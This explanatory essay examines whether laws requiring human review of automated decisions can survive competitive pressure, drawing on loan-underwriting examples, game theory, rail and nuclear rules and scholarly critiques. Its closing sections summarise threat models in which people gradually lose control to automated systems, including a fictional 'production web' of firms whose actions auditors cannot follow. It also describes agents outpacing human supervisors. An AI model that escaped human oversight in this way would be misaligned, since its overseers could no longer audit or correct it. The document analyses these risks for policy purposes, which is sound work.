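# Human review mandates for automated decisions: can law stop competition from removing people?

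## What a review mandate is and why competition works against it

A review mandate is a legal rule that a person must approve a machine's decision, check it on request, or be able to overturn it. Lawmakers have written such rules for credit, policing, welfare benefits and online speech, mostly because they think someone should be there to catch the mistakes made by software that scores and sorts people. In *Humans in the Loop*, a survey of this area of law, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report more than forty government policies requiring human oversight or involvement. But the firms under these rules compete with one another, and reviewers cost money. Scholars and regulators disagree about whether the rules can survive that competition.

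### One loan, four arrangements

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan, and the lender's software scores her below the cut-off. What happens next depends on where in the process the lender has put its staff.

The lender may leave the decision to a loan officer, who reads the whole file, including the score, and lends or refuses. It may have the software draft a refusal, which goes out only after an employee approves it. It may let the software send refusals by itself while an employee watches on a screen and can stop or change any of them. Or it may have an employee reopen the file only if the applicant complains.

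Writers usually describe human review with spatial metaphors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places people "in the loop" when they approve each decision, "on the loop" when they monitor and step in, and "over the loop" when they set objectives and look at aggregate results. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find these metaphors muddled and ask instead what happens if the person does nothing. No decision goes out until the loan officer or the approving employee acts, whereas refusals go out by default unless the monitoring employee intervenes. If the loan officer or approving employee stops working, applications pile up and the lender notices the same day, but if the monitoring employee stops paying attention, every refusal goes out and nothing looks wrong.

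That does not make a gate safer, because an employee can click "approve" all day without reading. Baum and Laux think an alert, well-prepared person at a switch may protect applicants better than a bored one at a gate. Even the loan officer can have little independence in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a police example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendations. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were fully automated when staff rely on its recommendations that heavily.

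Review after a complaint has a different weakness. For every applicant who does not complain, it amounts to full autonomy, where the machine's output takes effect with no person reviewing the individual decision. People complain only when they suspect a problem. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, imagined a customer who is pleased with the loan terms a bank's program offers and never complains, unaware that the program ignored facts about the customer's life that would have earned a bigger loan on better terms.

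A formal arrangement for human review is only part of what matters, so the law has also had to address the quality of that review. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) refers to a decision "based solely on automated processing", which means one without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. If any of these is missing, the review is usually nominal, or rubber-stamping, which satisfies the form of a rule but has almost no chance of changing anything. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes rubber-stamping more likely even when employers don't encourage it. A low override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is a rough sign of nominal review, though a rate near zero can also mean that the machine is very accurate.

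### What a lender gains by dropping review

Suppose a proper review of one loan application takes ten minutes. A reviewer can then do 48 in an eight-hour day, so a lender with 5,000 applications a day needs 105 reviewers. A rival that reviews only complaints, from perhaps one applicant in a hundred, needs two. The rival can use the savings on wages to offer a lower interest rate. If applications double, the rival rents more computing power, while the first lender has to hire and train about a hundred more reviewers.

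Human review also delays decisions, and the delay may matter much more when the customer is a software agent than when it is a person. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an experiment in which AI agents shopped for customers in a simulated market, businesses that answered first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even the model with the most varied choices, GPT-4.1 in a scenario about hiring contractors, took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. These were 2025 models in an artificial market, and newer ones may well shop more carefully. But if borrowers' agents behave anything like this, a lender that holds each offer for a human signature will lose customers before anyone compares prices.

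Human review also accounts for a larger share of the total time as the work around it speeds up. If a lender spends an hour on analysis and ten minutes on review, review takes a seventh of the total time. If the analysis falls to one minute, the same review takes ten elevenths. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect inside AI laboratories, where competitive pressure turns each remaining human step into a bottleneck. It quotes the AI developer Anthropic as reporting that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input.

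This argument assumes that review only adds costs, but a lender would object that good reviewers save it from bad loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and machine underwriting (the decision whether to lend, and on what terms) in a randomized experiment on car loans. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. The 2020 working paper gives the sample as 140,000 randomly assigned applications, which is large for this kind of test. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complicated ones, where one might have hoped they would be most useful. The experiment did not test how well people would do at checking the software's decisions. Khoei, who studied automated car-loan underwriting during the pandemic, found the opposite pattern. The software's default rates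 worsened substantially relative to those of human underwriters, especially among riskier borrowers, because the shock was outside anything in its training data. A prudent lender might therefore keep some underwriters in case of another such shock, even if the law did not require it.

However, self-interest leads a lender to catch only some of its mistakes. A bad loan defaults and shows up in the accounts. A wrongful refusal leaves hardly any trace, because nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender misses a small profit without knowing it, and the applicant goes without a car. Competition will therefore tend to preserve the review that catches bad loans and cut the review that catches wrongful refusals, which is the kind a mandate mostly exists to protect.

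*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) treats the end of human oversight as a technical matter. It argues that people will stay in oversight roles for as long as they remain competitive at the work, including monitoring, so the erosion of oversight "is just a matter of time." That forecast is plausible if the law does not intervene. A legal floor, meaning a minimum duty that binds all competitors, is an attempt to change the market. If every lender must pay for review, no lender can undercut the others by abandoning it.

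But a firm that is required to keep human review can still spend less time on it. If it cuts each review from ten minutes to twenty seconds, it needs four reviewers instead of 105, and a human still approves every file. This can happen without a manager ordering it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. Users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying attention to what they approve, while the agents produce material faster than anyone can meaningfully read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result oversight saturation and warns that it can set in unnoticed, long before a failure exposes it.

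### What review is for

Whether twenty seconds is too little time depends on what the reviewer is there to do. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify this, and they list nine possible roles, including protecting jobs. Four purposes matter most here: catching errors, giving the affected person a hearing, establishing who is responsible, and keeping people in control of the system as a whole.

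Michigan's unemployment agency is the standard example of human review catching errors. Its MIDAS system accused people of benefit fraud and began to seize tax refunds and wages with no human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to review alone. Even taken at face value, the figures suggest that reviewers stopped many false accusations but still let far too many through.

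A hearing is a separate benefit of review. The woman who was refused a car loan may want someone to listen to her and give reasons, even if the answer stays the same. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. They also infer that having a person present a decision may make it look more legitimate, whether or not the reasons that person gives are the real ones.

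Responsibility requires only that someone answer for the outcome, and the danger is that this person had no power over it. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest employee takes the blame, rather than the people who designed, bought and installed the system.

Keeping people in command concerns the system more than any single decision. Someone must be able to stop the software when it goes wrong, or take over from it. People can also set its pace. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could use human slowness to reduce the advantage of high-frequency trading, by requiring people to approve individual trades.

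A mandate can serve one of these purposes and fail another. The 20-second approval assigns some responsibility by putting a name on the woman's file, but it will catch almost no errors. Review on complaint gives her a hearing if she asks for one, but does nothing for Bygrave's contented customer. An employee who watches the software and can switch it off may keep the lender in control of it without ever speaking to an applicant. Different decisions also need different levels of oversight. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) accepts lighter oversight for low-risk processing and asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high.

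### From the French law of 1978 to the present rules

The idea is older than most of the technology. In December 1977 the French parliament adopted a bill on computing, files and freedoms, which became law the following month. Under Article 2 of the definitive text, printed as the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), courts may not use an automated profile of a person as a basis for any decision that involves judging that person's behaviour. Administrative bodies and private ones, such as banks, may use a profile for such a decision, but not as its *only* basis. Article 3 gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in any automated processing whose results are used against them.

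Few countries copied this before the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Bygrave counts less than a handful with similar provisions. Article 15 of the directive required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed exceptions for decisions made under a law with safeguards and for contracts. A lender, for example, could automate a refusal if it let the applicant give her point of view.

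The European Commission gave two reasons for Article 15 of the directive, which match two different purposes of review. The first was that people should have a part in decisions that matter to them, and they lose it when institutions decide on the basis of a "data shadow". The second was that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it and abdicate responsibility. This describes automation bias without using the term. The directive did little about it, since Article 15 covered only decisions in which no person took part. Bygrave tried to close this gap by arguing that a decision is still "solely" automated if a person formally signs it without actively assessing the machine's result. He also pointed out that the directive created a right and not a ban, so a country could comply while allowing automated decisions until somebody objected.

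Present laws build on these earlier rules. GDPR Article 22 keeps the right in the EU, again with exceptions. Britain has replaced its own version with new Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, an online copy of the text. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which are those in categories such as hiring or credit scoring that carry the Act's strictest duties. The Act divides these duties between the provider that makes a system and the deployer that uses it. The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms automate the removal of posts but requires qualified staff at the complaint stage, according to Schwemer and Koivisto's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Colorado requires a person to take part when public bodies use facial recognition. In medicine and law, sign-off rules require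 a licensed or named person to approve a decision or document and answer for it.

There are three positions in the debate over such laws. Supporters of a legal floor hold that a duty to review that binds every competitor removes the advantage of dropping people, and so stops the race to do it. Sceptics expect firms and agencies to meet the rule with a nominal human, whose presence makes a flawed system look respectable. *Humanwashing* (2026) and Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) take this view. Others would have the law regulate results, such as error rates and the quality of decisions, and let each firm decide how many people it needs to achieve them.

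## The case for a uniform legal floor

A two-player game shows how a legal floor could stop the race to drop reviewers, and how large the penalty for breaking the rule must be.

### Two lenders and a penalty

Suppose two competing lenders must each choose between having people review its decisions and automating them fully. Each earns 10 units if both keep human review and 8 if both automate. If only one automates, it undercuts the other and earns 13, while the lender that still pays reviewers earns 4.

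| The first lender's choice | Its earnings if the rival reviews | Its earnings if the rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 10 | 4 |
| Automate | 13 | 8 |
| Automate and pay a penalty of 5 | 8 | 3 |

Without a penalty, a lender earns more by automating, whether its rival reviews (13 against 10) or automates (8 against 4). The same is true for the rival, so both automate and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept reviewing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A joint promise to keep reviewing doesn't help, since each lender gains by breaking it.

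A lender earns 3 more by automating if its rival reviews, and 4 more if its rival automates. A reliably enforced penalty above 4 therefore makes review the better choice in both cases. Both lenders then review and earn 10 each, and neither pays the penalty. A penalty of 3.5 would be much less dependable. Two lenders that trusted each other would keep reviewing, but if both had already automated, neither would gain by returning to review alone.

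The penalty also has to depend on whether a firm automates. A 20% tax on all profits would cut the profit from automating from 13 to 10.4 and the profit from keeping human reviewers from 10 to 8, so automating would still be more profitable.

The weak point of the game is the payoff of 8, which assumes that two lenders earn less than before once both have cut their wage bills. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives one possible reason: dismissed workers are also customers. In its model, a firm that automates keeps the whole saving on wages, but every firm in the industry shares the resulting loss of sales.

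Suppose a task costs 100 when a worker does it and 70 when a machine does, so automating saves 30. The dismissed worker replaces only some of the lost income and spends less, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If there are two firms, each loses 17.5 of those sales. A firm that automates alone therefore gains 12.5, while its rival loses 17.5. If both automate, each saves 30 but loses 35, so both are worse off by 5. With more competitors, the incentive to automate grows because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales it causes.

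Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies, and only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. In the example, the tax would be 17.5, the part of the lost sales that falls on the automating firm's rival. Taxes on profits and a universal basic income don't change the incentive to automate. Voluntary agreements among firms fail for the same reason as the lenders' promise. The six remedies don't include a review mandate, but an enforced penalty for full autonomy would affect the same decision as the tax.

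The model is about mass layoffs, though, and a lender that dismisses a hundred reviewers will hardly reduce demand for car loans. Lenders might share other losses, for example if a scandal at one automated lender put borrowers off all of them. We can only guess whether such losses would ever outweigh the saving on wages.

### When firms profit together

The trap can also disappear as machines get cheaper. If the machine in the example costs 30 instead of 70, automating saves 70 per task while the lost sales stay at 35. Both firms now come out 35 ahead when both automate. (This is the simplest version of the model, in which every task is equally easy to automate. If some tasks are harder than others, firms may still automate too many of them.)

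In the lenders' game, this amounts to raising the payoff for joint automation from 8 to, say, 12. Each lender still automates whatever the other does, but now both are happy with the result. The losers are the applicants whom the software wrongly refuses. A mandate may still be a good law, as a limit on pollution can be, but it lowers each lender's payoff by 2. The penalty must also be higher. A lender facing an automated rival earns 12 by automating and 4 by reviewing, so only a penalty above 8 makes reviewing the better choice.

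Firms that remove human reviewers only because of competition should welcome a mandate, and might even ask for one. But if firms all profit from removing reviewers, they have reason to lobby against a mandate both before and after it passes.

American freight railroads look much more like the second case. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, required most trains to carry at least two crew members. Six railroads and two trade associations petitioned a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, to overturn the rule. They argued, among other things, that the FRA had ignored the "substantial" cost of labour. The court rejected their petitions in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule* reports that the trade group for six of the largest railroads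 also asked the Trump administration to repeal the rule. Companies that wanted protection from one another's cost-cutting would not have opposed it.

The rule survived anyway, on a 2–1 vote. The BLET, a union of locomotive engineers and trainmen, praised the administration for defending it in court. The FRA had received about 13,500 comments on its proposal, more than 98.5% in favour. So a rule can survive an industry's opposition, but train crews have unions and know whose jobs are at stake. People whom a lender's software has wrongly refused mostly don't know it, and they have no organisation of their own.

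### Early and later versions of the argument

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) made an early case for a uniform floor on human oversight of AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They expected companies that refused to replace employees with AI to lose out, like a clothing firm that kept its manual looms. They opposed making AI decisions fully autonomous, noting that a person in the loop could double-check irreversible ones. They urged firms and states to "coordinate on maintaining these standards" as competition grew. They also argued that companies accept safety rules in general more readily when the rules bind their rivals too.

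Their second reason for keeping people involved was that AI systems often produce reasonable but not highly reliable results. That argument weakens as the systems improve, while the argument from competition still holds and may get stronger, since a better machine makes the human reviewer look like a more wasteful expense.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also applied the argument to states, where it is harder to see what the penalty could be. They imagined military leaders who believe that giving AI weapons more control carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. Such leaders may well give the weapons more control. In the game's terms, the payoff for being the only side to keep human review is so low that no fine could make up for it. Confidence that the other side is also holding back could help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted international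 agreements to include robust verification and enforcement.

Later work has mostly developed parts of this argument. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter gathered thousands of signatures but produced no pause, as one would expect if restraint puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that, because highly autonomous systems typically act faster than people can react, developers may have to reduce the speed or scope of these systems' decisions until human supervisors can keep up. It doesn't present this as a rule for competitors, but without such a rule it is hard to see which firm would slow down first.

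### Railroads, reactors and medical devices

If a mandate is to do more than require a person to be present, someone has to work out what that person needs to be useful. Crootof and colleagues found three American industries where regulators had done this.

The FRA's rules for train control systems are the most detailed. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator must act, and explain what the automation has done and why. Screens may use no more than seven colours, and time-critical information must go in the centre. Companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later compare them with what happened in service.

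Nuclear regulation took its present form after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which an instrument wrongly showed that an open valve was closed. Certain applicants for a construction permit must now present a control room design that reflects the latest knowledge of how people work with machines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the details in 563 pages of separate guidelines, which cover alarms, displays and workstations. For certain medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to show by testing that the intended users can operate them effectively. Its guidance is looser, probably because hospitals and patients vary more than control rooms do.

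These are good examples of how to support a human operator, but weaker evidence that law can keep the operator there. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* states that the agency's earlier regulations assumed there would be a human operator but never explicitly required one. No federal regulation set a minimum crew size either, and the average crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology improved. More railroads have recently begun running trains with one person.

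The crew rule of 2024 is therefore a better test than the design rules, and its history shows how much the burden of proof matters. The FRA first proposed a minimum crew in 2016, after a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. It dropped the idea in 2019 because its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. An appeals court threw out that decision in 2021. The 2024 rule reversed the burden by making two people the default and requiring a large railroad that wants to run trains with one to show that this would be "as safe or safer". The railroads complained that the FRA still had no data against one-person crews. The Eleventh Circuit replied that an agency may act on other evidence, such as first-hand accounts of near misses and a rise of more than 40% in the rate of human-factor accidents between 2013 and 2022.

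The possibility of an exemption also helped the rule in court. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, the judges discounted the railroads' predicted labour costs partly because the FRA might approve some one-person crews. But this possibility also makes the floor conditional, because a railroad with good enough technology can get below it.

Nuclear power has moved in the same direction. A new licensing rule, which took effect on 29 April 2026 according to the American Action Forum (2026), creates a category of plant called "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires these plants to meet their safety criteria without human action and to rely on features that credible human errors cannot disable. "Generally licensed" operators replace the individually licensed ones that older rules required, according to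 the law firm Perkins Coie. The rule also lets companies propose their own operator staffing levels based on analysis, according to another firm, K&L Gates (2026). People still run these plants, but the legal requirements for operators are looser when safety does not depend on them.

Regulators in both industries require human involvement because they think it prevents accidents, and they relax the requirement when a company can show that it doesn't. These precedents give little support to people who want a floor for other reasons, such as giving applicants a hearing.

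### Fast and cheap decisions

Crootof and colleagues take all three of their examples from fields where failures injure or kill people and where expert agencies regulate heavily. They accept that such costly regulation may be harder to justify elsewhere. Not all of the examples involve automation.

The most obvious obstacle is the cost of staffing. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each decision, each review costs $5. That is 0.025% of a $20,000 car loan, which a lender could absorb. On a $20 card payment it is a quarter of the sum, and the customer would have to wait at the till for ten minutes. A system that made a million such decisions a day would need more than 20,000 reviewers. A uniform rule would impose these costs on every firm without reducing them, and customers would pay for them.

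Rules on design and testing carry over better, because their cost doesn't rise with every decision. Like makers of medical devices, a lender could run tests before launch, checking whether its reviewers can find errors planted in a sample of files. The test costs about the same whether the lender later handles a thousand applications or a million. A limit on how long reviewers work without a break would also be easy to copy from the railroads, although it would require some extra staff.

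Crootof and colleagues think that when there are only seconds to react, it may sometimes be safer to let the machine handle a failure by itself. A mandate for such decisions has to slow the machine down or give the person a different job, such as checking samples afterwards and stopping the system if they look bad. A uniform floor has its clearest advantage when the mandate slows the machine down. Much of the benefit of answering a borrower first comes from being ahead of other lenders, so if all of them must wait an hour, none loses its place. This works only where delay does little harm, which rules out cases like fraud detection, where blocking a payment an hour late is useless even if every other bank also waits.

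### What the floor depends on

Even for slower decisions, the argument needs several things to hold at once. One is that the law covers all the firms that compete with each other. If it binds only one of the two lenders, that lender reviews and earns 4 while its exempt rival earns 13. With no law, both would automate and earn 8, so partial coverage leaves the firm that obeys worse off than no law at all. *The Tragedy of Productivity* predicts this problem for national rules and compares them to labour standards under globalisation. Exemptions do less damage if the exempt firms don't compete with the others. For instance, the crew rule lets small railroads keep one-person operations they had already established.

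Coverage also matters along the supply chain, between the company that makes an AI system and the one that uses it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its product. In a small example using the paper's equations, the specialist is a lender, and each unit of safety in the lending system brings in 4, which the two firms split equally. Each firm pays the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 1 unit, so the system ends up with 2 and each firm earns 3.

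If a regulator requires the lender's finished system to reach 1.8 units, the developer can add nothing and earn 3.6, because the lender must make up the difference. The lender then supplies all 1.8 units and earns 0.36, which is still better than leaving the market. The system ends up slightly less safe than it was before regulation. If the regulator instead requires 2 units from the developer and 4 in the finished system, the system becomes twice as safe as it was before regulation, and each firm earns 4. Before regulation, each firm added too little because half of the benefit went to the other.

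This model is the best argument that a floor can help the firms it binds. It holds the split of revenue fixed. Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over the split, and they also find that weak rules on the specialist alone can backfire and that well-placed rules on both firms can benefit everyone. However, the result depends on customers paying for safety, and nobody pays a lender more for sparing other people a wrongful refusal. The model is also about partners in a supply chain, so we can learn little from it about two lenders competing with each other.

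A lender that considers only money will comply when compliance costs less than the expected penalty (the penalty times the chance of detection) plus the expected loss from a damaged reputation. The public may never hear of the offence, so the figures here exclude reputation. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, a fine must exceed 40 to deter a gain of 4, which is four times what an honest lender earns. If it catches one in fifty, the fine must exceed 200, and a lender might go bankrupt before paying it. Where automation is jointly profitable, both fines double.

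An inspector can count the people in a locomotive, and can count a lender's reviewers almost as easily. But a lender that gives its reviewers only twenty seconds per file can pass that inspection and still save most of the cost of careful review. Nuclear regulators partly address this kind of problem by approving the control room before a plant opens, and they can withhold the licence. A financial regulator could similarly bar a lender from using its software until the lender showed that its reviewers could catch errors. The regulator would still have to check later that the reviewers were getting enough time.

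The review must also be effective, or the floor will impose the same useless expense on every firm. Training reviewers once is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising a machine erodes the skills needed to supervise it, leaving people least prepared for the rare events when they are needed most. Employers and the law can also punish reviewers for using their judgment. Crootof and colleagues describe American doctors who must consult a risk score before prescribing opioids. The company behind the score says it doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. A loan officer who has to explain every override to a manager, but never has to explain agreeing with the system, will likewise learn not to overrule it.

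## The case that mandates will be emptied or bypassed

Firms and agencies can empty a human review mandate by keeping reviewers who change nothing, or bypass it by moving decisions to companies and countries that the law doesn't reach. Sceptics have made detailed arguments about both risks.

### How a safeguard becomes a loophole

Green makes the fullest case for emptying in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 documents from around the world. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores that American judges and child-welfare staff use. The argument has four steps:

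1. A government wants to use an algorithm that it doesn't fully trust, so it requires a person to oversee the results.
2. That person can't reliably tell the algorithm's good results from its bad ones.
3. The errors therefore remain, but the rule reassures legislators, judges and the public, and the government goes on using an algorithm that it should have fixed or dropped.
4. When the algorithm harms someone, the overseer takes the blame, and the people who chose the algorithm escape it.

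Twenty of the 41 documents restrict only "solely" automated decisions. Green thinks these restrictions give the weakest protection. In the most disputed uses, such as criminal justice and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision already, and elsewhere an agency can escape the rule by adding a nominal reviewer. Fourteen stress the official's discretion to disagree with the machine. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none gives a test for recognising it.

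In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of being arrested again, when passing sentence. The court knew the scores could be wrong or biased and relied on judges' discretion to deal with that. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show judges a score that may never do so. Green thinks the court should have examined the program's quality more closely.

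The weakest step in this case is the claim that people can't oversee the software. Green argues that agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it, and that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This is true of only some errors. A loan officer may be worse than the software at guessing who will default but still notice that the file mixes up two women with the same name. In Michigan, reviewers seem to have stopped many false fraud accusations.

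Green's survey calls the scope for better oversight "an open empirical question" and cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. One promising method is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. The survey therefore gives good reason to think most existing rules do little to make reviewers effective, but weaker reason to think no rule could.

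Green also argues that when people object to the purpose of a system, even skilled reviewers would only make it look more respectable. Many critics of police facial recognition, for example, object to the surveillance itself, and would object even more if the software were accurate. But the argument is weak for car loans, where hardly anyone wants to ban the software and people complain about its mistakes.

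### Reviewers with seconds to decide

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are effectively automatic because the people in them only rubber-stamp the results. One of Wagner's examples is the driver who must take over when a self-driving car gets into trouble. Drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately, by which time the emergency is usually over.

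The second example is the border officer who receives an alert about a passenger. The EU border agency Frontex has said that a guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that officers get much longer to assess an alert. Officers are also unlikely to ignore an alert, partly because police use each search to find out how well the software works. This part of the account relies on conversations with people who know the field, so it is less reliable than the driving studies. The third example is Facebook's outsourced moderators, who had a few seconds for each post and dealt with thousands of cases a day.

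Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation: reviewers have too little time, training, support, information or authority, they must adapt to the system when it should adapt to them, or they bear heavy liability if something goes wrong. The last is surprising, since sign-off rules are based on the idea that liability makes people careful. Wagner suspects that a firm may hire someone mainly to be liable. Both can be true, and which one applies probably depends on whether the reviewer has the time and authority to refuse to sign off.

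Wagner also counts a very low override rate as a bad sign. Some regulators agree, but Green thinks this view leads to an odd result, because officials who trust an algorithm only if staff often overrule it should improve it or stop using it.

Wagner proposes applying the rules for full automation to quasi-automation as well, so that a company could no longer escape them by having a nominal reviewer. A lender would then have to give its reviewers enough time and training, or admit that its software makes the decisions. This makes the emptying of mandates look more like a drafting mistake than an inevitable outcome. But somebody would still have to decide which lenders are quasi-automated. Wagner et al. (2025) returned to the subject and again asked what data, options and time reviewers get.

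Until the law changes in this way, a nominal reviewer can leave people worse off than no reviewer at all. Some GDPR protections apply only to solely automated decisions, so an applicant whose file a reviewer glances at for twenty seconds may lose rights she would have had if software alone had made the decision. *Humanwashing* finds a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. The directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so it gave firms a reason to claim that one did. The paper suggests asking anyone who advertises a human in the loop what effect that human has on decisions, and what evidence there is for it.

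Even a rule that works at first can weaken as reviewers lose the skills they need. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) also describes this danger. A lender that automates today can staff its review desk with former underwriters, but in twenty years it may have only people who have never decided a loan themselves.

### Who takes the blame

The last step in Green's argument, that overseers take the blame, draws on Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". The most recent case in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the car maker's automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Yet within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver.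 The driver may well have been looking at a phone, so the blame had some basis, but the job was to watch a machine that almost never needed help, which people do badly.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed its operators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief had chosen to use the software.

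Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. According to Elish, this was because investigators had months to find the software fault before the public heard about it, and because the technicians couldn't have known that anything was wrong. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators could see that the plant was malfunctioning but didn't have the information to fix it, and newspapers blamed them.

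A loan reviewer who misses a mistake is in a similar position to the operators at Three Mile Island. Because the file was on the screen, it is easy to say afterwards that the reviewer should have noticed the mistake. A mandate that puts a person in front of every file creates this problem unless it also holds the employer responsible for how long that person had to read it. However, Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not court judgments, and we can't infer from a few famous accidents how often reviewers are blamed.

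### Making agencies justify the system first

Green would make an agency justify both the algorithm and its human oversight, in two stages, before using either, and would not simply remove the reviewers.

The agency first writes a report. Some uses are ruled out no matter how accurate the software is, and Green would include police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency must consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how strongly independent tests support the algorithm.

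| | The decision needs little judgment | The decision needs much judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is trustworthy | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |
| The algorithm is not trustworthy | Mostly or only people | Only people |

Where the table gives a decision "mostly" to people, the algorithm may help only if research shows that it improves their decisions. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can. Researchers would test how people and the algorithm work together, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who will use it, and the agency would keep monitoring the results after launch. None of the policies in the survey required such tests.

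In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The council discusses the report in public before voting on it. State and federal agencies could use the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must respond to public comments.

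This shifts the burden of proof onto the agency, as the 2024 train crew rule shifted it onto the railroads. It also replaces thousands of small checks with a single report, which a council can read more carefully than a clerk can read each of hundreds of files in a day.

But the remedy is itself a mandate, and an agency can satisfy it without meaningful review. It can commission a flattering test or give the council more documents than it can read, and a council that wants the savings may not examine the evidence closely. Vendors also update their software, so an approval may soon apply to an outdated version. Green wrote about governments, and a lender has no council. A financial regulator would have to take the council's place, and it is hard to imagine the public voting on every bank's credit model.

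### How a mandate is bypassed

The second sceptical argument applies even if a government solves all these problems and its reviewers do careful work, because the rule is then expensive to follow. Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and published a version at the ICML machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could gradually lose their influence over society, without any AI plotting to take it, because machines become the more competitive choice for almost every role, including making decisions.

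"Gradual Disempowerment" lists human oversight mandates among the possible remedies for AI displacing people, but treats them as stopgaps. As machines improve, insisting on a human gives up more value, so anyone who gets round the mandate has more to gain. Some countries will decline to adopt one, and they may become the most powerful, leaving the others to choose between following them and losing influence.

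In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) had already told a fictional story about how this might happen among firms. Software that advises managers gradually takes over the managers' work. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they come to prefer dealing with one another. Firms that insist on human workers can't compete on price and go out of business. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight end up forming a "production web", supplying each other without needing anyone outside it. Auditors can't follow what the web does because it leaves no records that people can read.

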